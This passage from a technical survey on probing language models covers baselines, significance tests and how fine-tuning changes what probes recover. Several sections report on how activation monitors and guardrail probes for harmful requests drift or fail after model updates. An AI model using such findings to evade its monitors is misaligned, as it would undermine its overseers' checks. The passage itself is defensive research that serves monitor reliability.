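Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $B_b$ is the set of examples in block $b$. The $j$-th example has hidden state $h_j$ and correct label $y_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $b$ gives to that label. Without a probe, the tense labels would take 100,000 bits. A probe that learns the task from a few hundred sentences makes the code much shorter.

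Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but it needed many more examples, and the code for the random tags was 75% longer. Code length also ranked layers more consistently than accuracy did. Layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 with every random seed, but its accuracy was higher with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%). This stability shows that the measure is repeatable, but its ranking could still be wrong, because nobody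 knows which layer encodes parts of speech better.

Description length would be most useful for tasks such as Tense, where scores cluster around 90%. A probe might reach the same accuracy on a base and a tuned model but need far fewer examples on one of them. The code lengths are comparable only if both models are tested with the same probe, blocks and sentence order. But a short code doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a probe can learn an obvious cue from very few examples.

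### Models with random weights

A random-weight baseline shows how much of a score comes from the model's architecture rather than its training. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the extraction and probing, preferably with several sets of random weights.

The result of a random-weights control depends on which weights are randomised. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. On a part-of-speech task with 48 tags, a probe on the word vectors alone reached 91.3%, a probe on the first random layer 95.7%, and a probe on the first trained layer 97.8%. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer added to the word vectors. The corresponding code lengths were 462, 294 and 192 kilobits, which separate the trained and random layers more clearly. Randomising the word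 vectors too would have removed what ELMo had learned about individual words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such baselines should be standard. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity related to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many brain regions. In a similar test on a language model, the paper probes a BERT with entirely random weights for the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and the probe predicts it better than chance.

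Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a mathematical argument that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough set of random nonlinear features. In their simulation, a probe recovered two underlying coordinates almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide, as it did from a trained network. Hidden states in current language models are much wider, with thousands of dimensions.

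But the simulation had only two underlying variables, and sentences are far more complicated. Probes on Jawahar and colleagues' random version of BERT recovered sentence length well but did no better than chance on BShift. Width alone does not make every property easy to recover, so each task needs its own random baseline.

In one test on image models, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one style and tested it on another with the same underlying properties. This test would also suit text. For example, training a tense probe on novels and testing it on customer calls would show whether it had learned something that holds outside novels.

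### Text-only classifiers and held-out words

A text-only classifier uses the sentence itself instead of the model's hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, a high probe score shows little about what the language model has computed. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses both a random-label control and the strongest classifier its authors could build from surface differences. Both are necessary because the random-label control tests how well the probe can memorise labels, while the text-only classifier tests whether the labels are easy to predict from the text alone.

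*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text. It compared the probes with classifiers that used sequences of two to four characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, or the average of the model's input vectors. Both the probes and the word classifiers did well, so the information was clearly present in the hidden states, but extracting it didn't require a language model.

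The text-only baseline is the same for a base model and its tuned version because both process the same text, so subtracting it from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged. The same is true of a baseline with fully random weights, because the two models share an architecture. These baselines help readers judge each score on its own, but they don't explain why one model scores higher than the other.

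A researcher can investigate the gap between the tuned and base models by comparing them on the sentences that the text-only classifier gets wrong. If the tuned model's advantage disappears there, it probably came from the same cues the classifier used. Mislabelled sentences will be more common in this subset, so the researcher should check a sample by hand.

Features that a probe might memorise can also be kept different between the training and test data, as SentEval does with the target words in its Tense task. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes to detect errors planted in the context of a problem. Because the digits, units or length of an altered value could give the error away, it also tests the probes on a type of error that was missing from training. When sentences are built from templates, the test set should use templates that were missing from training, because otherwise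 a probe can learn which template goes with which label.

Related texts also need to stay in the same data split. Laubrock kept each human text with all the AI versions derived from it, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

### Seeds, layers and small differences

A single trained probe can be misleading. Zhou and Srikumar found that the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs on a preposition-meaning task. A linear probe trained until it converges should vary much less, because its training has a single best solution, but a probe that stops after a fixed number of passes may not reach it. Five random seeds per model are enough to reveal a serious problem. If the training set is a sample from a larger one, each run should also use a new sample.

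Probe settings such as the weight penalty, number of hidden units and decision threshold should be chosen using the validation set. The search needs to cover the same range of options for both models, but the chosen settings can differ, because a penalty that suits one model's hidden states may be too strong for the other's.

The layer should also be chosen on the validation set. Suppose probes on a model's 33 sets of hidden states each have a true accuracy of 75%, and their test errors are independent. By luck alone, the best of the 33 test scores would be about 0.9 points too high with 10,000 test sentences and about 2.8 points too high with 1,000. Probes on different layers of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but it can still be as large as the effects many comparisons look for. Laubrock avoided the problem by fixing the layer in advance at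 two thirds of the model's depth.

Now suppose that a probe scores 75% on the tuned model and 73% on the base model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n} + \frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test sentences. With 10,000 sentences, this is 0.62 points, and the two-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error is 1.96 points, and the same gap is about 1.0 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

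However, the scores aren't independent, because both probes classify the same sentences and usually find the same ones difficult. A paired test takes this into account. McNemar's test ignores the sentences that both probes get right or both get wrong, and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. If the tuned model's probe alone is right on $b$ sentences and the base model's probe alone on $c$, the difference in standard errors is

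$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Both rows below show scores of 75% and 73% on 1,000 sentences:

| | Only tuned right ($b$) | Only base right ($c$) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes make mostly the same mistakes | 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Probes make nearly unrelated mistakes | 203 | 183 | 1.0 |

A gap of 20 is borderline evidence of a real difference if the probes disagree on only 100 sentences, but weak evidence if they disagree on 386. The second result matches the calculation for independent scores. The percentages alone don't show how often the probes disagree, so researchers should save the prediction for every test sentence.

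McNemar's test can compare two models' accuracy but not their macro F1, which isn't an average over sentences. A paired bootstrap works for both. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items, with replacement, and recalculates the gap between the models each time. For customer calls, it should draw whole calls, because turns from the same call aren't independent. Laubrock similarly drew each original text together with the versions derived from it.

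Neither test accounts for variation between training runs, so a researcher should repeat the comparison for every seed.

Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test to estimate how much data a comparison needs. On Tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT reliably from averaged word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. Training BERT on scrambled text lowered its BShift accuracy by about 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect that difference. Zhu's later paper on fine-tuning performance says that SentEval's datasets are usually hundreds of times larger than necessary, but this is too optimistic for most comparisons between a base and a tuned model, where the gaps are often only a few points.

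Testing many tasks also increases the risk of a false positive. If tuning changed nothing and a researcher ran ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. The Holm correction, which Laubrock applied to 18 comparisons, keeps that chance to at most 5% by requiring stronger evidence for an effect.

A probe's accuracy can be significantly above chance but still low. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the three-way classifier for Llama-3.1-8B beat chance (p < 0.001) but was only 51.5% accurate, compared with 34.6% for a random control. Two very different directions in the hidden states also gave almost the same accuracy. A probe's weights are therefore only one of several possible solutions, so a change in them after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model encodes the property differently.

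### The minimum to report

These checks are practical even on a large scale. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes*, used control tasks and description length to verify linear probes on 208 datasets and 59 language models. Once a researcher has saved the hidden states, only the random-weight baseline requires running another model. A trustworthy comparison between a base and a tuned model should report at least:

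- the type and size of the probe, its training settings, and how the researcher chose them;
- the number of training and test items per label, and which related items stayed together;
- the scores of both models at every layer, marking the layer chosen on validation data;
- the average and spread over at least five seeds;
- the gap between the models with a 95% interval from a paired method, and the number of comparisons made;
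- the accuracy of both models on the real task and on a control task, as separate figures;
- the scores of the strongest text-only classifier and of a random-weight model on the same test set;
- the scores on words, templates or speakers that were missing from training;
- the results of a second kind of probe, especially if they disagree with the first.

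## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Researchers can train a new copy of the probe on the fine-tuned model's hidden states (a retrained probe) to test whether the probed property is still recoverable. They can also apply the base model's probe unchanged (a transferred probe) to test whether the property is still encoded in the same way as in the base model. Fine-tuning can greatly lower the transferred probe's score without changing the retrained probe's.

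### Retraining a probe or transferring it

In a retrained comparison, the researcher runs the same sentences through both models, trains a probe on each and compares the test scores. In a transferred comparison, the researcher trains a probe on the base model and tests it on the fine-tuned one, so only the test sentences have to go through the fine-tuned model. The probe's weights, its offset and the scaling of the hidden states stay unchanged. Transferring the probe only works if the two models have the same width, layers and tokenizer, as a model and its fine-tuned version normally do. Recomputing the scaling on the fine-tuned model would undo part of the change, so a report should list that as a separate condition.

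With two labels, a linear probe gives each sentence the score

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ its offset. If tuning moves the hidden state from $h$ to $h + \Delta$, the score changes by $w^\top \Delta$, so only movement along $w$ matters. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers, with $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$. A sentence at $(1.5, 0.2)$ scores 3. If tuning moves it to $(1.5, 4.2)$, it still scores 3, although it has moved a long way. If tuning moves it to $(0.5, 0.2)$, a much shorter distance, the score drops to 1.

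Tuning can also shift every score by about the same amount. Suppose a positive score means "past tense" and every score falls by 4. Past-tense sentences still score higher than present-tense ones, so the AUROC stays the same, but the probe now labels most sentences "present". Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with probes for harmful requests. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then swapped in an updated model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons. Such a probe would look broken if judged by accuracy alone, so researchers should also report a transferred probe's AUROC. If only the accuracy has fallen, they can try refitting $b$ before concluding anything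 about the property.

### Reading the scores together

The table shows how to combine a transferred probe with the two retrained ones. The numbers are invented accuracies on BShift, where guessing gives 50%.

| | Retrained linear | Retrained MLP | Transferred linear | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86 | 88 | 86 | starting point |
| Tuned model A | 86 | 88 | 85 | preserved: the old boundary still works |
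| Tuned model B | 86 | 88 | 60 | moved: a straight boundary still works, but not the old one |
| Tuned model C | 74 | 87 | 58 | no longer linearly readable: only the MLP probe still does well |
| Tuned model D | 73 | 75 | 57 | not recovered by either kind of probe |

Some other combinations of results suggest a mistake. A transferred probe is itself a linear probe, so retraining could in principle have found the same weights. If the transferred probe does clearly better than the retrained one, the retrained probe probably had too little data or poor settings. A drop in the MLP probe's score alone is harder to interpret. If the MLP probe outperformed the linear probe on the base model, tuning may have removed only information that a linear probe couldn't use. If it didn't, poor training of the MLP probe is the more likely cause.

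Results often fall between the rows. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning for which task the prompt had assigned to a given entity. The transferred probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a probe refitted at each step fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. They warn that the gap between the two scores does not separate rotation from lost information. The refitted probe may have found a different cue for the same label, and the remaining drop may only mean that the property is no longer in a form that a linear probe can read.

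### Why a probe can survive a rotation

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of movement. Its probes detect whether a request is harmful, rather than a grammatical property. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tested each probe on types of prompt missing from its training data.

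Tsatsos took four foundation models and applied their probes to the developer's instruction-tuned version of each and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 outputs selected with the help of its reasoning model R1. For every model, Tsatsos also computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and measured how far this direction had rotated. The table gives AUROCs.

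| Base model | Base | Distilled: transferred | Distilled: retrained | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: transferred | Instruction-tuned: retrained | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
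| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but applying a model's probe to its successor changed the probe's AUROC by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose the probe's weight vector $w$ points from one class average to the other, and tuning rotates the line between the averages by an angle $\theta$. The distance between the averages along $w$ then shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. The rest of the separation is perpendicular to $w$, so it doesn't affect the probe's score. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the original separation along $w$.

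That loss looks even smaller as an AUROC. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d'$ widths apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.921. After a 30° rotation, the separation is 1.73 and the AUROC 0.890, a drop of only 0.03.

The successors also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models did, which hides some of the loss from transferring a probe. Comparing the transferred and retrained probes on the same successor is fairer, and the transferred probe is worse in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. In the terms used above, the property was mostly preserved but had moved a little.

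On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay in directions the probe doesn't use. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because it comes from four model families and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent pattern. The finding of little change is also uncertain, since the interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the test folds share training prompts.

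A large angle is therefore weak evidence that a probe has stopped working, and it isn't evidence that tuning targeted the property. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the one for harmfulness in every family. These results don't show that a probe for sentence length or tense would transfer equally well.

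### When transferred probes fail

Probes transfer much worse on other models and properties. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The transferred probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons. In a sample of 42 comparisons, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which fits the "moved" row of the table.

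The failure rate depended heavily on the property being probed. Probes for private information dropped this much in 57% of comparisons, but probes trained on XSTest did so in only 8%. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of property may have contributed to Tsatsos's good results. Some of the difference is a ceiling effect, though, because the XSTest probes in Duan's study started at a median AUROC of 0.993 and the privacy probes at 0.848. By the formula above, the same 30° rotation would lower AUROC by about 0.01 for the XSTest probes and about 0.035 for the privacy probes.

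*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness carried over well from base models to their post-trained versions, while the direction for refusing requests carried over poorly.

When a probe trained on the base model fails on the tuned model, researchers can test whether an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) accounts for the change in hidden states. They run the same unlabelled sentences through both models, fit a map from the tuned model's hidden states to the base model's, and apply the old probe to the mapped states. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and such a map restored their performance in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the change can involve stretching and shearing as well as rotation. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*,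 Alpman and Altun (2026) used a fitted rotation to transfer probes between unrelated model families, although this worked less well for predicting a model's own behaviour than for predicting properties of the input.

### Small average changes in BERT

Most of the evidence on grammar comes from older studies of BERT and related encoders, each fine-tuned on a single classification or labelling task. These studies trained a new probe for each model, so their results cannot show whether a property stayed in the same place in the representations or moved.

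*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing. It then trained small neural probes on eight linguistic tasks. For five of these, the table gives the original BERT's F1 score in percent, followed by the change in points after fine-tuning. The last column is for BERT with random weights.

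| Probing task | BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Links between words | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Merchant and colleagues describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed (±0.7 points). Across all eight tasks, 13 of the 24 changes fall within that range. The other 11 are larger, and the losses on semantic roles and word links after SQuAD are about four times the seed variation. Their broader conclusion that fine-tuning caused no catastrophic forgetting is much better supported, because even these losses are small compared with those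 from random weights.

They also tested syntax with a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

matches the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree. Tuning on parsing improved this probe's results from about layer 5 upwards. MNLI and SQuAD lowered them slightly, mainly in the final layer.

A third method needed no labels. For 5,000 tokens, the researchers computed the similarity between each pair of hidden states in the original BERT and again in the tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The lower layers had barely changed. After MNLI tuning, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. But this method uses the angles between hidden states, which stay the same if all the states are rotated together, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a probe trained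 on the original model will still work on the tuned one.

The same method showed that tuning changed the hidden states much more on text from the tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. SentEval's sentences come from novels, so a model tuned on customer calls could keep its SentEval scores just because tuning had little effect on that kind of text.

### A gain that depends on pooling

*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) applies linear probes for three SentEval tasks to BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. It compares averaging the hidden states of all tokens (mean pooling) with using only the opening marker's hidden state (CLS pooling).

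The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

| Model and probing task | CoLA, CLS | CoLA, mean | SST-2, CLS | SST-2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BShift | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa, BShift | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT, BShift | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
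| RoBERTa, CoordInv | +1.84 | +0.02 | −0.63 | −3.83 |

Much of the word-order information that BERT seems to gain from acceptability tuning was already in the original model, on tokens other than CLS. The original BERT with mean pooling did about as well as the tuned one with CLS pooling, and the gain from tuning is less than a third as large with mean pooling as with CLS pooling. A researcher who used only CLS pooling could easily conclude that tuning had taught BERT about word order, since swapped words usually make a sentence unacceptable.

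The likely explanation is that fine-tuning trained the models to classify sentences from the opening marker alone, which encouraged them to gather information there. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues measured how widely the marker's attention was spread, using its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attention on token $i$. The entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 2.3 when it is spread evenly over ten. They tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with the classifier either on the opening marker or on the average of all tokens. The entropy of the marker's attention rose sharply in the last three layers in the first version, but changed little in the second, where the marker had no special role. This supports the explanation, though it covers only one model and one tuning task, and wider attention doesn't prove that the marker gathered information about word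 order.

The choice of pooling can also hide a loss. After sentiment tuning, RoBERTa's CoordInv score fell by only 0.63 points with CLS pooling but by 3.83 with mean pooling. The CLS score was already low before tuning, so it had less room to fall. Using the last token to represent the sentence in a decoder-only model raises the same problem.

The losses after sentiment tuning appear with both kinds of pooling, so a better marker cannot explain them. Mosbach and colleagues looked for deeper changes by attaching the original word-prediction layer to the tuned models and measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose after both kinds of tuning, and more after SST-2. When they put the original upper layers back, they found that the damage came mostly from the last layers.

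This test has the same weakness as a transferred probe. The word-prediction layer had learned to work with the base model's hidden states, so it would do worse even if tuning had only rotated them. Higher perplexity confirms that the hidden states changed, but not that they lost grammatical information. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether tuning removed the information or only made it linearly inseparable. An MLP probe on the same hidden states would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

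### Losses in the upper layers

The drop can look large if a study reports only the final layer. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks, then trained linear probes on every layer to predict properties of single words, such as part of speech. For most tuning tasks, BERT's scores held steady up to layer 9. Scores for RoBERTa and XLNet began to fall at layer 5, and by the upper layers they had dropped by as much as 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. But the best layer of each tuned model stayed within 2% of the original. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) also found that XLNet's final layers lost more than BERT's.

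Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relocates linguistic information to the lower layers, but their layer scores fit a simpler account in which the upper layers lost information, or at least made it harder to recover, and the lower layers kept what they had. The lower layers already encoded these properties before tuning, and no layer of the tuned RoBERTa or XLNet did better than the original model's best.

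Tuning also made the information less redundant. Durrani and colleagues ranked individual neurons (single coordinates of the hidden states) by their usefulness to the probe, then trained new probes on only the top or bottom 5%. In the original XLNet, a probe on the bottom 5% predicted parts of speech with 91.2% accuracy. After tuning on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell to 10.3% for the bottom 5% but was still 94.7% for the top 5%. A probe trained on all the neurons would show little of this change.

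### The tuning task and the number of updates

Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a score depends partly on how well the tuning task fits the probed property. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tested this by probing for the meaning of prepositions, such as whether "in" expresses a place ("in the kitchen") or a time ("in March"). They also used their clustering method to measure how far each class was from its nearest neighbour.

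| BERT fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to nearest class | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 87.75 |
| the same task | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| a related task about prepositions | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| part-of-speech tagging | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so tuning on it rewards BERT for ignoring the differences between prepositions that the probe relies on. Tuning pulled the classes closer together, and the probe's score fell by 4.5 points. Zhou and Srikumar describe this as removing information, but they also report that straight boundaries could still separate all the classes in the tuned model. The smaller gaps made the classes harder to tell apart on new examples, which is a milder change than removing the information.

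They also found that fine-tuning mostly kept the arrangement of the classes. Even in the upper layers, the distances between classes before and after tuning were correlated above 0.5. Individual classes still moved in different directions, so a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model could do well where one transferred from the base model would fail.

The amount of training can matter even more than the task. Mosbach and colleagues' comparison of CoLA and SST-2 varied both, because their settings imply about 800 weight updates for CoLA and 2,100 for SST-2. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) separated the two by tuning BERT on samples of different sizes. The table gives the change in last-layer BShift accuracy, in points, from a starting score of 83.2%. QQP is the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

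| Tuning task | Full training set | Full set | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

Tuning on all of QQP lowered BShift accuracy nearly to chance, but tuning on 7,000 examples lowered it by only 5.7 points. The larger set has more varied examples and leads to more weight updates, so Mehrafarin and colleagues kept the number of updates constant. One pass through all of QQP left accuracy at 73.3%. The same number of updates on 7,000 examples, about 52 passes, left it at 73.2%, so the drop came from the number of updates rather than the variety of the data.

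Both the task and the number of updates affect the linguistic knowledge that a fine-tuned model encodes. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' BShift results, tuning on 7,000 CoLA examples raised the score by 6.1 points, while tuning on 7,000 MNLI examples lowered it by 8.8. They also say that models tuned on equal amounts of data encode similar linguistic knowledge whatever the task, but these results contradict that.

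Some of the changes were reversible. When the researchers tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, the probe scores ended up close to those from tuning on CoLA alone. After tuning on QQP, further tuning on a paraphrase task with only 3,600 examples did not undo the drop in scores. A recovered score doesn't show whether the information survived the first round of tuning or the model relearned it in the second.

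### Before saying that knowledge was gained or lost

A probe score can change for many reasons besides the model gaining or losing knowledge. The table lists the main ones and how to check for them.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance, in the probe or in the fine-tuning run | Train several probes per model, and fine-tune several copies with different seeds |
| The information is on different tokens | Use at least two kinds of pooling on both models, and compare any gain with the base model's best pooling |
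| The information is in different layers | Compare the scores at every layer |
| The property no longer suits a linear probe, or suits it better than before | Train small MLP probes on both models |
| The hidden states shifted or rotated (transferred probes only) | Report the AUROC, refit the offset, then retrain the probe |
| One model had more training than the other | Match the number of weight updates |
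| Tuning mainly affected text from its own domain | Repeat the task with sentences from that domain |
| The probe relies on a shortcut that tuning made easier or harder to use | Score the exceptions to the shortcut separately |

If a gain remains after these checks, tuning has made the property easier to recover but has not added information about the sentence. If a loss remains, the researcher can say that none of the probes recovered the property as well from the fine-tuned model as from the base, at any layer or token position tested.

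Matching the number of updates usually requires an extra model. For a model tuned on customer calls, a researcher could tune a second copy of the base model on general instructions, with the same settings and number of updates. A drop in probe accuracy that appears in both copies comes from further training in general, and only the difference between them can be due to the calls. A researcher with only one published checkpoint can't make this comparison or measure how much fine-tuning runs vary, and should limit any claim to that checkpoint.

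## What instruction tuning changes in large language models

The BERT studies fine-tuned a model on one task at a time, while instruction tuning covers many tasks. Its most obvious effect is that the model answers requests instead of just continuing the text. Tuning could cause this by changing what the hidden states encode, or how the model uses the information they already encode to produce its output.

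### Grammar before and after tuning

The benchmark *Holmes* includes eleven pairs of models, each made up of a foundation model and a tuned version of it. Its 208 datasets fall into five groups: morphology (the forms of words), syntax (sentence structure), semantics (meaning), reasoning (including negation and speculation) and discourse (how parts of a text relate). Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's last layer and calculated the model's mean winning rate, or how often it beats the other models. The table gives the change in this rate after tuning, in percent, for eight of the pairs and on average.

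| Tuned model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | −8 | +5 | −6 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | +9 | +6 | 0 | +7 | +1 | +4 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | +24 | +13 | +3 | +3 | +13 | +10 |
| Vicuna 13B | +26 | +9 | 0 | +8 | +2 | +7 |
| Orca-2 13B | 0 | −4 | −6 | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| Tülu-2 13B | +6 | +3 | −13 | +1 | −13 | −4 |
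| Flan-T5 11B | +9 | +1 | −3 | +6 | 0 | +1 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | +41 | +15 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +12 |
| Published average, 11 pairs | +10 | +5 | −3 | +4 | −1 | +2 |

The published averages differ slightly from the averages of the individual results, which are +12 for morphology, +3 for reasoning and about zero for discourse. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions.

A winning rate measures a model's rank, not its accuracy. If twenty models score between 90% and 91% on a dataset, half a point of accuracy could move a model past ten of them. So a 10% gain in morphology doesn't mean that probes recovered 10% more information, and the change in accuracy could be tiny. Tuning also has a small overall effect compared with model size. Within the Pythia family, winning rates range from about 20% for small models to 60% for large ones.

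The four 13B models in the table started from the same foundation model, yet their morphology changes range from 0 to +26. Waldis and colleagues suggest that instruction quality explains much of this difference, since Vicuna was tuned on about 125,000 good instructions and Tülu on about 330,000 of lower quality. That is plausible, but fewer instructions can also mean fewer weight updates, and the number of updates made a large difference in BERT. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

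Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves models' ability to mimic language more than their ability to understand it, because morphology and syntax improved while semantics and discourse declined. Reasoning doesn't fit this account, since they count it as understanding and it improved almost as much as syntax. The categories are also debatable, since *Holmes* follows SentEval in classifying main-clause tense as semantics.

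Li and Subramani report accuracy, which is easier to interpret. They applied linear probes for eight types of English inflection to four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and averaged the accuracy over all layers. Tuning changed accuracy on the five common types, such as plurals and past tenses, by less than one percentage point in every pair. Accuracy on the rarer types changed more, as these figures for two of the pairs show (percent, before and after tuning).

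| Inflection | Test words | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3,587 | 97.4 → 97.2 | 95.7 → 96.5 |
| Past tense | 1,003 | 96.9 → 97.3 | 94.2 → 94.5 |
| Third person ("calls") | 249 | 90.1 → 91.3 | 85.6 → 77.4 |
| Comparative ("longer") | 76 | 79.7 → 86.3 | 80.2 → 64.7 |
| Superlative ("longest") | 52 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 68.8 → 63.0 |

The rare types all improved in Gemma and all got worse in Qwen, so tuning has no consistent effect on them. The samples are small, and Qwen's fall of 15.5 points on comparatives amounts to about 12 words.Qwen's losses on rare types don't show up in its overall accuracy, which is 0.1 points higher in the tuned model than in the base model. The plain average of its accuracies on the eight types, which gives rare types equal weight, is 3.5 points lower.

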